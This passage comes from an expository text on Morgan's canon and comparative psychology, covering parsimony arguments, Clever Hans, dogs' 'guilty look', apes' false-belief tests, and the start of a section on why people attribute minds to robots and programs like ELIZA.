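Some critics of the canon think that evolution gives us a reason to prefer higher explanations, at least for apes. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued that if chimpanzees behave as we do, the simplest assumption is that similar mental processes are responsible. Otherwise we would have to suppose that evolution had produced the same behaviour in two different ways.

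A small family tree shows how the count works. Humans and chimpanzees are more closely related to each other than to monkeys, so monkeys can serve as the outgroup, a more distant relative used to infer what the common ancestor of all three was like. Suppose that humans and chimpanzees comfort the losers of fights and monkeys do not. Suppose also that humans do it out of empathy, and that monkeys and the common ancestor of all three lack empathy. The number of new mental processes that must have evolved then depends on why chimpanzees comfort losers.

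| Why chimpanzees comfort losers | Where something new evolved | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy, as in humans | Once, in the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees | 1 |
| A different process that monkeys lack | Once in the human line and once in the chimpanzee line | 2 |
| Associative learning, which monkeys also have | Once, in the human line | 1 |

De Waal's argument compares the top two rows, where shared empathy requires one evolutionary change and the alternative requires two. It doesn't count against the bottom row's explanation, that chimpanzees comfort losers because they have learned that they benefit from it. That learning uses an ability their ancestors already had, so nothing new had to evolve in their line, and the explanation requires the same number of evolutionary changes as shared empathy. Its proponents still have to explain why monkeys, which can learn in the same way,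 never pick up the habit, though the reason might be how monkeys live. Most of the lower explanations that psychologists actually propose, including Heyes's, are of this type.

Sober agrees that de Waal's hypothesis is more parsimonious when it requires fewer changes, but he doubts that this is enough to make it more probable, because some changes are much more likely than others. Suppose that empathy had a 1 per cent chance of evolving in the ancestor of humans and chimpanzees, but a 10 per cent chance in the human line, where brains grew most. Suppose too that the other process had a 30 per cent chance of evolving in the chimpanzee line. Then the history with two changes has a probability of about 3 per cent (0.10 × 0.30), and the history with one change about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, and others would favour de Waal. Sober concludes, more modestly than de Waal, that the presence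 of a trait in humans raises the probability that chimpanzees have it too, though perhaps only from very low to fairly low.

### Morgan's evolutionary argument

Morgan also argued from evolution, but for the lower explanation, and philosophers have generally thought that his argument fails. Sober used to agree with them. According to Heyes, he pointed out that under Morgan's method of variation, a species could have a higher faculty without a lower one as easily as the reverse, so the method gives no reason to prefer either explanation.

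In *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) defend Morgan against the charge that his reasoning is fatally flawed. They find two assumptions in it. The first is that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one. Morgan does seem to have believed this, since he wrote of higher faculties evolving "from their lower precursors". The second is that a new faculty evolves only if it gives the organism a new adaptive benefit.

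The assumption about dependence is not sufficient by itself to justify the canon. If every animal that can reason can also learn by association, then associative learning must be at least as probable as reason in any given species. But the canon requires a comparison between an animal that has only the lower faculty and one that has both. Suppose a species has the lower faculty with probability 0.9 and the higher one with probability 0.6. Every species with the higher faculty also has the lower one, so the probability that it has both is 0.6, which leaves 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 for the lower faculty only and 0.1 for neither. The species is twice as likely to have both faculties as to have only the lower one. If an animal then does something that either faculty could produce, we can rule out that it has neither, but the odds remain two to one in favour of both.

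These odds depend on the assumption about advantage. Suppose associative learning already lets a dog do everything its way of life requires. A dog that could also reason would then do no better than its rivals. Natural selection would not have favoured reason, so reason would probably not have evolved, and 0.6 would be far too high a figure for the higher faculty.

This argument works if associative learning is enough for everything the dog does, but Morgan applied his canon to single actions. Tony's success with the latch doesn't show that reason would have been useless to him. His ancestors might have needed it for hunting, in which case he could have used it at the gate as well. That would fit the clause Morgan added in 1903, which lifts the canon when there is independent evidence of the higher process, since that evidence might come from another activity where the process is useful.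 A higher faculty may also be useful because it does the same job faster, as understanding latches would have done for Tony. Finally, some traits spread by chance or as side effects, so the assumption about advantage is not always true. Clatterbuck and Sober say that their main aim is to locate the argument in Morgan's thinking, not to defend it or the canon. The argument is about evolved animals, and whether anything like it applies to machines is a separate question.

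Heyes discusses two similar modern arguments. The first is that associative learning might be so effective that natural selection rarely favoured anything more sophisticated. The second is that more sophisticated processes might need larger brains, which use a lot of energy. She agrees with Fitzpatrick that such considerations can also support higher explanations. A species with a complicated social life might gain a great deal from understanding other minds, and some species do have large brains. Evolutionary reasoning can therefore make a lower explanation more probable for a particular behaviour in a particular species, but it doesn't support a general rule of preferring lower explanations.

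### Errors in both directions

Karin-D'Arcy defends the canon mainly because she thinks it pressures psychologists to "dig deeper" when they design experiments. She illustrates the need with a driver who moves off when the light turns green. The driver may understand that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned script for traffic lights, or may only have learned that people honk at drivers who wait. The driver would behave the same way in all three cases, so an observer would need further tests to tell them apart.

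The example counts against a popular argument from analogy, which holds that if chimpanzees behave as humans do, they must have the same mental process that causes the behaviour in humans. If people can drive off at a green light for three different reasons, the argument is unreliable even when comparing one driver with another. Karin-D'Arcy also thinks it starts from the wrong species. Humans and apes have evolved separately since their lineages split, so neither should be the standard for the other. Her default would be whatever primates, mammals or animals in general have in common, and she would require evidence for anything more specialised. If an experiment finds no difference between apes and people, she thinks it sensible to conclude that the people are acting like apes.

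De Waal accused scientists of a double standard for crediting people with intentions and self-awareness in almost everything they do together while refusing to credit apes that behave similarly. He called this refusal "anthropodenial". *Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* notes that biases, such as the conviction that humans are exceptional, can produce this mistake too. Fitzpatrick cites de Waal and the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss in support of a symmetry objection to the canon, which holds that under-attribution is as much an error as over-attribution, so there is no reason for a rule that guards against only one of them.

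Defenders of the canon can reply that Morgan's remark about neighbours already answers the charge of a double standard. We have seen other people plan, explain themselves and change their minds, so we don't rely on one piece of behaviour when we judge them. This seems right, and it explains why a psychologist might treat a person and an ape differently on the same evidence, but not why she should conclude that the ape lacks the ability.

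The other reply is that the two errors are not equally common. If people are much more inclined to over-attribute, a rule that favors lower explanations might produce balanced results, as Washburn's image of the tipping boat implies. This is an empirical claim, and it may hold for pet owners but not for professors. Karin-D'Arcy speaks of pressure on comparative psychologists, but Fitzpatrick asks why it should go in only one direction, given how long trained psychologists attributed everything to conditioning. A bias is also hard to correct without knowing its size, and the conservative canon makes the same correction for a researcher who loves chimpanzees as for one who already doubts that they think.

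Heyes thinks researchers now make two mistakes, which she calls "simple-mindedness" and "association-blindness". Simple-mindedness is accepting associative learning as the explanation whenever it fits the data. Association-blindness is failing to consider it at all. She says many recent studies, very often of primates, report that animals understand something and don't mention that associative learning might explain the results.

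The second mistake is serious because associative learning is widespread and powerful. Experimenters have found it in every major group of vertebrates, and in honeybees, snails and flatworms. It also has large effects outside the usual laboratory tasks. Male blue gouramis, a kind of fish, that had learned that a light signalled a female's arrival fathered about ten times as many young as males that had not. People rely on associative learning too. In one experiment, participants chose between two options using numbers on a screen and a stranger's advice, each of which was reliable at some times and misleading at others. Their brain activity suggested that they were learning how far to trust each source by comparing what they expected with what they got, which is how most theories say associative learning works. Heyes argues that if associative learning can guide a decision like that, it is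 a serious candidate for explaining why a chimpanzee picks a particular pipe. She wants psychologists to consider it in every case without treating it as the default.

### What comparative psychologists think of the canon

Critics may have been attacking a rule that few researchers follow. *Morgan's canon and the associative–cognitive distinction today*, by Voudouris, Farrar and colleagues, reports the 2025 survey of comparative psychologists' views on the canon, the distinction between associative and cognitive processes, and the role of parsimony in interpreting behaviour. The respondents do not seem to tie the canon to that distinction, so Fitzpatrick's conservative canon may describe what researchers write better than what they believe. *Morgan's ghosts* (2025), in the same issue of the journal, adds that researchers still value the canon but use it more flexibly and less dogmatically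 than in the past. The claim that they still value it is easier to accept than the claim that their use of it has changed, because a survey taken at one time cannot show a change.

In another survey, *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70 per cent of participating researchers somewhat or strongly agreed that the canon is important for interpreting experiments. They may disagree with the philosophers less than this figure suggests, because many of those who also wrote comments said that the canon is ambiguous or warned against applying it blindly, and most of its defenders were defending a related principle, such as parsimony. A researcher who agreed might therefore hold any of Fitzpatrick's versions, or only the view that people should consider the alternatives. The survey recommends that researchers explain why they favour one hypothesis over another, because different readers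 will understand an appeal to the canon differently.

### Evidentialism and the likelihood ratio

Fitzpatrick would replace the canon with a principle he calls evidentialism. Under it, researchers should not endorse an explanation of an animal's behaviour if the available evidence gives them no reason to prefer it to a rival, whether the rival is higher or lower. Evidence includes anything relevant, such as the animal's brain, its way of life and the abilities of related species. If Horner's experiment were the only evidence, and both explanations fitted it equally well, an evidentialist would endorse neither. She would agree with followers of the restraining canon that nobody has shown that the chimpanzees cared, but she would also regard the claim that they were only after the rustling as unproven.

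A likelihood ratio makes it possible to say how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the rival. Heyes suggested an experiment that would give the chimpanzees' case a useful ratio. A partner sits in the next enclosure and the sound of unwrapping comes from there, but the chooser can see that her partner has not unwrapped anything and gets no treat. If she likes the sound, she should go on choosing the generous colour. If she cares about her partner, she should stop preferring it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probabilities are these:

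- If she likes the sound, the probability that her preference continues is 0.8.
- If she cares about her partner, the probability that her preference continues is 0.2.

If her preference continues, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 in favour of the rustling explanation. If it disappears, the ratio is again 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, but in favour of caring. When both explanations make an observation equally probable, the ratio is 1 and the observation favours neither. The ratio for the main result of the original experiment was roughly 1, and this is when people invoke the canon.

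The probability of an explanation depends on both the ratio and how probable the explanation was beforehand. Suppose a researcher who knows chimpanzees well starts out thinking that caring is three times as probable as liking the sound. After a ratio of 4 in favour of the sound, her odds are four to three for the sound, or about 57 per cent if these are the only two possibilities. Facts about a species' brain and relatives can affect her starting odds. In these terms, Carruthers and Shettleworth argued for starting odds that favour lower processes, and Fitzpatrick objected that the right starting odds differ from species to species.

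If chimpanzees care about others, one would expect them to care more about relatives, friends and animals that have recently done them a favour. Horner and colleagues looked for such differences in the original experiment and found none. Heyes counts this in favour of the rustling explanation, which predicts no difference, though she concedes that the measure may have been too crude to detect one. However, the chimpanzees were more likely to choose generously just after their partner had tried to attract attention, for example by scratching herself or making a noise. Heyes reports this finding, but her explanation doesn't account for it. Neither result seems strong enough to decide between the two explanations.

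Evidentialism has its own difficulties. Nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for an explanation that makes no definite predictions, and Heyes complains that it is often hard to tell what researchers who offer higher explanations are claiming about an animal's mind. For example, the claim that a chimpanzee cares about others does not by itself imply that she cares more about her sister. Evidentialism also depends on which rival explanations count. An ingenious critic can always invent another one that fits the data, perhaps by supposing a special history of rewards for each animal, and if all of these counted, an evidentialist could never endorse any explanation. Fitzpatrick can answer that an invented history is implausible given what else we know about the animal, and that this knowledge is part of the evidence. But two researchers with the same data can still disagree about how plausible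 a rival is. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, which introduces a set of journal articles on the dispute, concludes that general principles like Morgan's canon will not bring progress, and recommends analyzing the competing positions carefully instead.

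## Testing rival explanations of animal behaviour

In a story dating back to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a dog tracking an animal reaches a three-way fork in the road. It sniffs at two of the roads, then runs straight down the third without sniffing. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and ‘Mere Association’*, lists this among the anecdotes from which ancient writers knew about intelligent animals. The dog may have reasoned that the animal must have taken the third road because it had not taken the other two. But it may instead have smelled the trail on the third road from where it stood, and the story fits both explanations. To separate them, an experimenter could lay a trail as far as the fork and leave no scent beyond it. A dog that reasons by elimination should still run down the last road without sniffing, while a dog that relies on scent would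 have no reason to.

Researchers generally start by listing the rival explanations and looking for a situation in which they predict different behaviour, so that the result will have a likelihood ratio far from 1. They keep the people involved from knowing anything that could influence the outcome. Then they run the test and repeat it, ideally with other animals and in another laboratory.

Associative learning belongs on almost every list of rival explanations because it is so widespread. Buckner mentions that experimenters have found basic conditioning even in rats' spinal cords after disconnecting them from the brain. He also borrows a definition from Sober that suits experimental work, on which one mechanism is higher than another if it would allow an animal to do everything the other allows, and more. To test for the higher mechanism, the experimenter has to put the animal in a situation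 where the extra ability ought to show. If the ability doesn't show, and the animal had a fair chance to use it, that is evidence against the higher explanation.

### Clever Hans

In 1904, crowds gathered in a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Hans answer questions, mostly by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him, and Hans could apparently read, add, name musical notes and give the day of the week for a date. In September, a commission that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf investigated and found no tricks.

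That left several explanations. Von Osten believed that Hans could think, and that his hearing was acute enough to pick up questions von Osten spoke only inwardly. Some critics attributed everything to "suggestion" without defining the term. Hans might also have been reacting to signs that his questioners gave unknowingly, but nobody had yet shown that such signs existed.

*Clever Hans* describes how Oskar Pfungst decided between these explanations. If Hans could think, he should be able to answer when nobody present knew the answer. Pfungst worked in a large canvas tent in the courtyard, away from the crowds. In most of the tests he kept von Osten from asking the questions, and he made friends with the horse until it answered him as readily as it answered von Osten. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody did, so that no one could blame the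 failures on the horse being tired or confused. To test reading, he had someone show Hans a number card that none of the people could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans heard both.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading number cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
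| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Hans did slightly better with the calendar, getting four of 14 dates right although the questioner did not know the answers. But the man who looked after him was standing nearby and happened to know what days those four dates fell on. When Pfungst asked about dates further away, "both man and beast were hopelessly lost". This showed that nobody in the tent, not just the questioner, should know the answer.

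Pfungst still had to find out how the answer reached the horse. He fitted Hans with blinders 15 centimetres square so that the questioner could stand where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans got two right out of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89 per cent right out of the 56 in which he could, so the blinders themselves were not putting him off. In the other 11 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, because the horse strained and tore at his lines to get a view.

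Von Osten had first supplied a smaller pair of blinders, and in 39 of the 108 tests with them nobody could tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72 per cent of these doubtful cases correctly. They could have ruined the experiment, because von Osten counted them as tests in which Hans had not seen the questioner. On that count, Hans would have got about half of his unseen questions right and would have seemed not to need visual signs.

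Pfungst found the signs by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner would bend forward very slightly to look at the horse's foot, and Hans would start tapping. When the taps reached the number the questioner expected, the questioner's head would jerk up a little and Hans would stop. Observers with stopwatches tried to confirm that the head moved before the horse reacted. They succeeded with Pfungst and Schillings, another regular questioner, but the measurements were much less clear for von Osten, whose movements were the smallest.

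Pfungst ran a more convincing check by making the movements on purpose. When he bent down to write a note, Hans began to tap, although nobody had asked him anything. When Pfungst told him to tap 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Pfungst could also reproduce the details that spectators had taken for signs of thought. If he jerked his head slightly late, Hans would already be lowering his foot again and would pull it back, as if he had noticed a mistake at the last moment. Von Osten leaned further forward when he expected a large number, and the further anyone leaned, the faster Hans tapped. This explained why Hans tapped faster when the answer was large, which people had admired.

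Hans had therefore learned to respond to slight movements rather than to do the arithmetic von Osten was trying to teach him. He reacted accurately, in about three-tenths of a second and from up to three and a half metres away, to movements that most spectators could not see even when they watched for them. Even under the lower explanation, then, Hans was remarkably good at detecting movement.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear his inner speech, and he ran experiments to prove it. In 20 tests he thought he was blocking the sound, and Hans got 95 per cent of the answers wrong. In 28 tests he let the sound through, and Hans made no mistakes. The results fitted von Osten's theory because his expectations controlled the head movements that Hans responded to. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans often answered correctly with his ears covered, and even when Pfungst had not silently asked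 the question.

Pfungst then took the horse's place in a laboratory. He asked 25 people to think of a number, tapped with his hand, and stopped when he thought he saw a signal. All but two made the same involuntary movements as Hans's questioners, usually of less than a millimetre. None worked out what he was looking for, and very few noticed that they had moved. Some who later learned what it was found it almost impossible to keep still. Honest people who are trying to be careful can therefore still give an animal the answer, which is why experimenters need blinding.

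### The guilty look

Dog owners often say that their dog looks guilty when they come home after it has done something forbidden, even before they discover what it did. A dog that feels guilty must in some way be judging its own behaviour against a rule. A rival explanation is that the dog is reacting to its owner's scolding. Owners can't tell which explanation is right from everyday experience because they mostly scold dogs that have misbehaved.

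In 2009 the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz studied the "guilty look" in 14 dogs by varying what the dog did separately from what its owner believed it had done. The owner told the dog not to eat a treat and left the room, and the experimenter then either let the dog eat the treat or took it away. When the owner came back, the experimenter said whether the dog had obeyed, and sometimes this was false. Owners scolded the dogs they believed had disobeyed and greeted the others warmly, so some dogs were scolded without having eaten the treat, and some that had eaten it were greeted warmly. The look should depend on what the dog did if it expresses guilt, and on what the owner believed if it is a response to scolding.

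Dogs showed more of the "guilty look" when their owners scolded them, whether or not they had eaten the food. The effect was strongest in dogs that had not eaten it, which is hard to explain if the look expresses guilt. Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs’ ‘guilty look’ influenced by the dogs’ action*, suggest that dogs that had eaten the food may have been expecting trouble, while the others were more surprised and so more frightened.

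Owners could reply that they meant the look a dog has before anyone scolds it. In 2012, Hecht and colleagues asked owners to judge from their dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food, and the owners did better than chance. But they had already seen how the dog behaved in an earlier trial, so they may have relied on what they knew about the dog. The owners who were most likely to be judging by the greeting itself could not reliably tell whether the dog had eaten the food.

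Ostojić and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on 96 dogs in Croatia. The experimenter either let the dog eat a piece of ham or took it away, then put another piece in its place for half the dogs in each group. This separated two possible triggers, what the dog had done and the sight of the missing food. The owner came back without knowing what had happened, watched the dog for ten seconds without speaking or touching it, and then said whether it had eaten the ham. Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the ham, 26 said that their dog had eaten it, and so did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not.

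The owners' judgements were thus no use as evidence of what the dogs had done, though the dogs might still have felt something their owners could not see. Ostojić and colleagues also point out a weakness in their design. The experimenter stayed with the dog and, if it hesitated, sometimes tapped beside the food to draw its attention. A dog might have taken the tapping as permission to eat, or the stranger's presence might have made it forget the command. The researchers suggest using an automatic device to deliver and remove the food.

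### Whether apes read minds

Since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind, psychologists have been trying to find out whether apes can tell what others see, know or believe. In 2000, Brian Hare and colleagues had a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one compete for two pieces of food. Both chimpanzees could see one piece, but a barrier hid the other from the dominant. Subordinates, who would normally lose any food that a dominant wanted, tended to go for the hidden piece. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees know what other chimpanzees can and can't see.

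Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli soon reported a version of the experiment in which subordinates did not prefer to approach the hidden piece. Another group later found the preference again when the two pieces were further apart, so the result seems real, but it seems to depend on the layout of the room.

Povinelli and Vonk used their behaviour-reading model to make a more basic objection. Once the subordinate has noticed which way the dominant is facing and whether anything is in the way, she can act on this directly, using a rule such as "dominants go for food that they have been facing". *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* gives a similar rule, that someone will approach an item if her eyes are open and her body is turned towards it. A chimpanzee that followed such a rule would do exactly what a chimpanzee that thinks about seeing would do,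 so repeating Hare's experiment with more chimpanzees would not show which explanation is right.

A false-belief test seems to help separate rival explanations, because what someone believes then differs from what is true. In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues adapted one from research on human infants. They showed short films to 41 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans while an infrared eye tracker recorded where the apes looked. In the films, an actor watched an object go into one of two hiding places. While he was not watching, the object was moved from there and then removed from the scene. When the actor came back to search, the apes tended to look where he wrongly believed the object was. They could not simply have been looking where they themselves thought it was, since they had seen it removed.

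Heyes also proposed a lower explanation for this result. She suggested that features of the film unrelated to minds might have drawn the apes' attention to one side, and that this could be checked by replacing the actor with something inanimate. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) did this in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*. The apes paid attention to the main events but made far fewer anticipatory looks and showed no significant tendency to look at the correct side. This counts against Heyes's explanation, but less strongly than it might have, because with fewer looks any tendency was harder to detect.

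The control did not address Povinelli and Vonk's objection. An ape could pass the original test by following the rule that people look for a thing where it was when they last faced it. It could have learned that rule by watching keepers look for their keys.

Heyes, and later Povinelli and Vonk, had proposed a test that would be harder to pass by following a rule about behaviour. The animal is given an experience of its own that affects what it should think others can see, without being shown how anyone else behaves. Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, used two barriers that looked alike from a distance. Some apes could discover that their barrier was opaque, and others that they could see through theirs from close up. All of them then watched the same film, in which an actor went behind such a barrier while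 an object changed place. None of the apes had seen how people behave behind a barrier like this, so a rule about behaviour predicts no difference between the groups. An ape that uses its own experience to work out what the actor saw should expect him to make a mistake only if it has learned that the barrier is opaque.

Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked towards where the actor would wrongly expect the object to be, while those that had experienced it as see-through did not. This is the best evidence so far that apes do more than read behaviour. A critic could still say that the apes had learned what they themselves could do behind the barrier, such as keep track of an object, and expected the actor to be able to do the same. But applying one's own limits to someone else is much of what people mean by taking another's point of view. Animals can also fail this test. In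 the 2024 study on novel barriers, dogs did not use their own experience in this way.

More recent work has studied what apes tell people rather than what they look at. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, reasoned that only an animal that represents another's ignorance should be able to act on it, for example by communicating. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You*, a bonobo saw a treat such as a grape go under a cup, and on some trials Townrow saw it too. He then asked where the food was and waited ten seconds. The bonobo generally waited for him to hand over the treat if he had seen it hidden, but quickly pointed to the right cup if he had not.

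The bonobos clearly adjusted their pointing to their partner, which is more than looking at a screen. But a bonobo could do this by following a rule, such as pointing when the person has not been facing the cups. The design also risks giving unintended cues, a problem Pfungst would have recognised. Townrow had to know where the grape was on some trials and not on others, so nobody could blind him to its location, and a person who knows the answer may sit or glance differently from one who doesn't. The fixed ten-second wait reduces this risk but does not remove it.

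Amanda Royka and Laurie Santos raised a narrower objection in a letter to the journal. Townrow and Krupenye (2025) explain in *Reply to Royka and Santos* that one aim of their study was to find out whether apes can represent ignorance or only something like knowledge, and that Royka and Santos think the data fit both. A bonobo that can register only what its partner knows could hold back when he knows about the food and point the rest of the time, without ever thinking of him as ignorant. Tauzin also responded to the bonobo study in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, and concluded that this ability can play a central role in dealings between humans but not in those between apes. None of these critics denies that the bonobos pointed more when their partner had not seen the food, but they disagree about what the bonobos had in mind.

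### How tests go wrong

Townrow and Krupenye tested three bonobos. Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, called the work a "valuable contribution" in a report by the radio station KNKX (2025), but said it would be nice to see it done with more individuals. If each animal were equally likely to lean either way, all three would lean in the predicted direction by chance one time in eight. Experimenters compensate by giving each animal many trials, which can establish what these three bonobos do but provide little evidence about bonobos in general. Pfungst needed only one horse because von Osten's claim was about that horse.

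Repeating a study with new animals is the obvious remedy, but researchers seldom do it. In *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, Farrar, Ostojić and Clayton surveyed 210 researchers, who agreed almost unanimously that replications are important and too rare. About 73 per cent thought that parts of the field could face a "replication crisis" if people tried to repeat most of its studies. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, and people who worry about replication may have been more likely to answer. Their worry is still reasonable. Worsfold and colleagues ended up with too few birds for a firm result even with scrub jays, which are among the most studied animals in the field. Attempts to repeat the infant studies behind the apes' false-belief test have had mixed success.

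Selective publication makes matters worse. Researchers in the same survey said that most of their studies are published, but that the unpublished ones often had negative or inconclusive results, or results that called a favoured theory into question. A reader who finds five published successes can't tell how many failures went unpublished. The respondents were more wary of bias in the field than in their own work. Few admitted to questionable practices, such as running many analyses and reporting only the ones that worked, but in about 80 per cent of responses they said that other researchers do such things sometimes or often. These accounts can't both be quite right, and von Osten's experiments on hearing suggest that people are poor judges of their own influence on a result.

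Another common failing is to think up a rival explanation after seeing the data and stop once it fits, without saying how it could be tested. Heyes also came up with her explanations of the chimpanzees' generosity and the apes' eye movements after the experiments, but this was acceptable because she said what further test would show her to be mistaken. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, by Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer, reports the psychologist Daniel Hanus's argument that an associative explanation deserves preference only if it yields a clear and precise prediction. Beckers, De Houwer and Dwyer agree that prediction matters, but they caution that an explanation isn't true just because it predicted a result, and that people who favour higher explanations can stretch theirs after the fact just as easily.

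Critics can stretch "associative" so far partly because the word is, as Beckers and colleagues describe it, shorthand for a whole class of models, some much more complex than others. One model may predict that an animal will prefer the left-hand cup while another predicts that it won't, so someone who says only that the behaviour "could be associative" has made no prediction that an experiment could prove wrong. To offer a real rival explanation, they would have to say which events the animal has linked, how it came to link them, and what it should do next. Heyes did all of this in her explanation based on the rustling paper.

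The boundary between association and cognition is also hard to draw. Buckner distinguishes two ways psychologists have tried. Some look at the kind of model, associating rules and propositions with cognition and linked nodes with association. Others use behavioural tests that only a thinking animal is supposed to pass. In a well-known test with five items, the experimenter rewards an animal for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then offers it B and D together for the first time. B and D have each earned food in one pairing and not in the other, so an animal that picks B seems to have worked out the order.

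But when B earned nothing, it appeared next to A, which always earned food, whereas when D earned nothing, it appeared next to C, which earned food in only one of its two pairings. If B gains some of A's value, a model made entirely of associative links also predicts that the animal will choose B. The animal would then count as cognitive by the behavioural test and as associative by the kind of model. Buckner says that a recent generation of models appears to meet the existing criteria for both, and that this has left researchers increasingly unsure how to apply the distinction. He wants to reform it by using behavioural tests and models together, so that each improves the other. Until somebody manages this, comparing two particular models seems safer than asking whether an animal's behaviour is "associative" or "cognitive".

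Beckers and colleagues recommend that opponents design experiments together. Each side must state its predictions in advance, and both must agree that the result could decide between them, so neither can invent a rival explanation afterwards. They also recommend registering the predictions and having reviewers examine the plan before anyone collects data. Michael Waldmann and Dominic Dwyer, who come from opposite sides of the dispute, have tried to plan such an experiment. It would compare one feature of one reasoning model, how it handles uncertainty about causes, with a few associative models that they specify beforehand, and they do not expect it to settle whether animals reason.

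## What makes people attribute minds to robots

If Washburn was right that people tend to find human thoughts everywhere, observers who want to correct for this need to know how strong the tendency is and what strengthens it. Some of the clearest evidence comes from things that certainly have no mind.

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed 34 women students a stop-motion film of cardboard shapes, about two and a half minutes long. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. Heider and Simmel asked the students only to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the actions of living beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The one student who described the film in geometric terms still called the large triangle "he" once.

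In a second experiment, Heider and Simmel told 36 students to treat the shapes as people and asked what each was like. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, quarrelsome or something similar, and half said the triangles were two men fighting over a woman. When another group watched the film backwards, nearly everyone still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The order and timing of the movements therefore seem to have shaped what people saw. For example, a sudden impact looked like a blow, and two shapes that kept moving together looked like allies. Heider and Simmel offered these explanations tentatively, since they had not varied one movement at a time. They also admitted using some anthropomorphic words to describe the film themselves, because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

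Language can have a similar effect without any movement. In 1966, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword, changed "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and fitted the result into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "my boyfriend made me come here", it would answer "your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it could reply with a stock phrase such as "please go on".

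Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences. This is the kind of anecdote Romanes collected, and it has more than one possible explanation. For example, she may not have wanted her boss to read what she was typing. But it suggests that people can treat a program as someone to confide in even when they know it is a program.

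### Three causes of anthropomorphism

In 2007, the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise, based on one factor about knowledge and two about motives.

The first factor is the knowledge about humans that comes to mind. People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they start from this knowledge when they meet something unfamiliar. They may then correct their first impression if they know how the thing works. Morgan's chronometer made the same kind of mistake when it supposed that every other timepiece ran on a mainspring, but it did not correct itself. The theory predicts that people will describe a robot in human terms more often if it resembles a person, and that an engineer who has another way of understanding the robot will do so less often.

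The second factor is effectance, psychologists' term for the wish to predict and control what happens. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner follows the same route every morning, then one day stops in front of the sofa. Its owner had no reason to wonder about it before, but now wants to know what it will do next, and can find an answer by supposing that it is looking for something.

The third is the wish for company. A lonely person with nobody to talk to has more reason to see a robot as someone with a mind.

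*Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) lists experiments that fit each part of the theory. People tend to explain a machine's behaviour by its intentions when they know little about computers, feel that they lack control over a situation, or expect to deal with the machine again. Unpredictable agents seem to have more of a mind than predictable ones, and lonely people more often explain the behaviour of non-human things in mental terms.

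These findings matter when someone offers an attribution as evidence that a robot has a mind. If a lonely man would call his robot affectionate whether or not it felt affection, his statement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence about what the robot feels. Unpredictability is more complicated, because a creature that acts on beliefs and desires can be hard to predict from its surroundings alone, but so can a faulty machine.

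### Agency and experience

People also judge minds on more than one dimension. In 2007, Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare the mental abilities of 13 characters, including an adult human, a dog, a frog, a chimpanzee, God and a robot. The answers fell along two dimensions. *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people see a moving gelatine object they are meant to eat, describes these as agency, which covers self-control and morality, and experience, which covers sensations and feelings such as hunger, fear, pain and joy.

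The robot scored below adult humans on both dimensions, but much further below on experience. *Mind Perception in HRI* reports that it scored moderately on agency, the ability to plan and control itself, and higher than the dog, the frog or the chimpanzee. The robot and God tied for the lowest score on experience. Few comparative psychologists would accept the agency ranking as an assessment of chimpanzees; the ratings reflect how people commonly picture machines and animals.

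*Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* suggests why people credit robots with agency more readily than with feeling. Machines are built to calculate, plan and carry out tasks, so people can usually credit one with agency and still think of it as a machine, but they regard feeling as part of what makes someone human. Even before looking at any evidence, an observer will therefore find it easier to say that a robot "knows where the dock is" than that it is unhappy. As a result, people may accept weak evidence that a robot understands something, yet reject claims that it has feelings without considering the evidence.

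### Appearance

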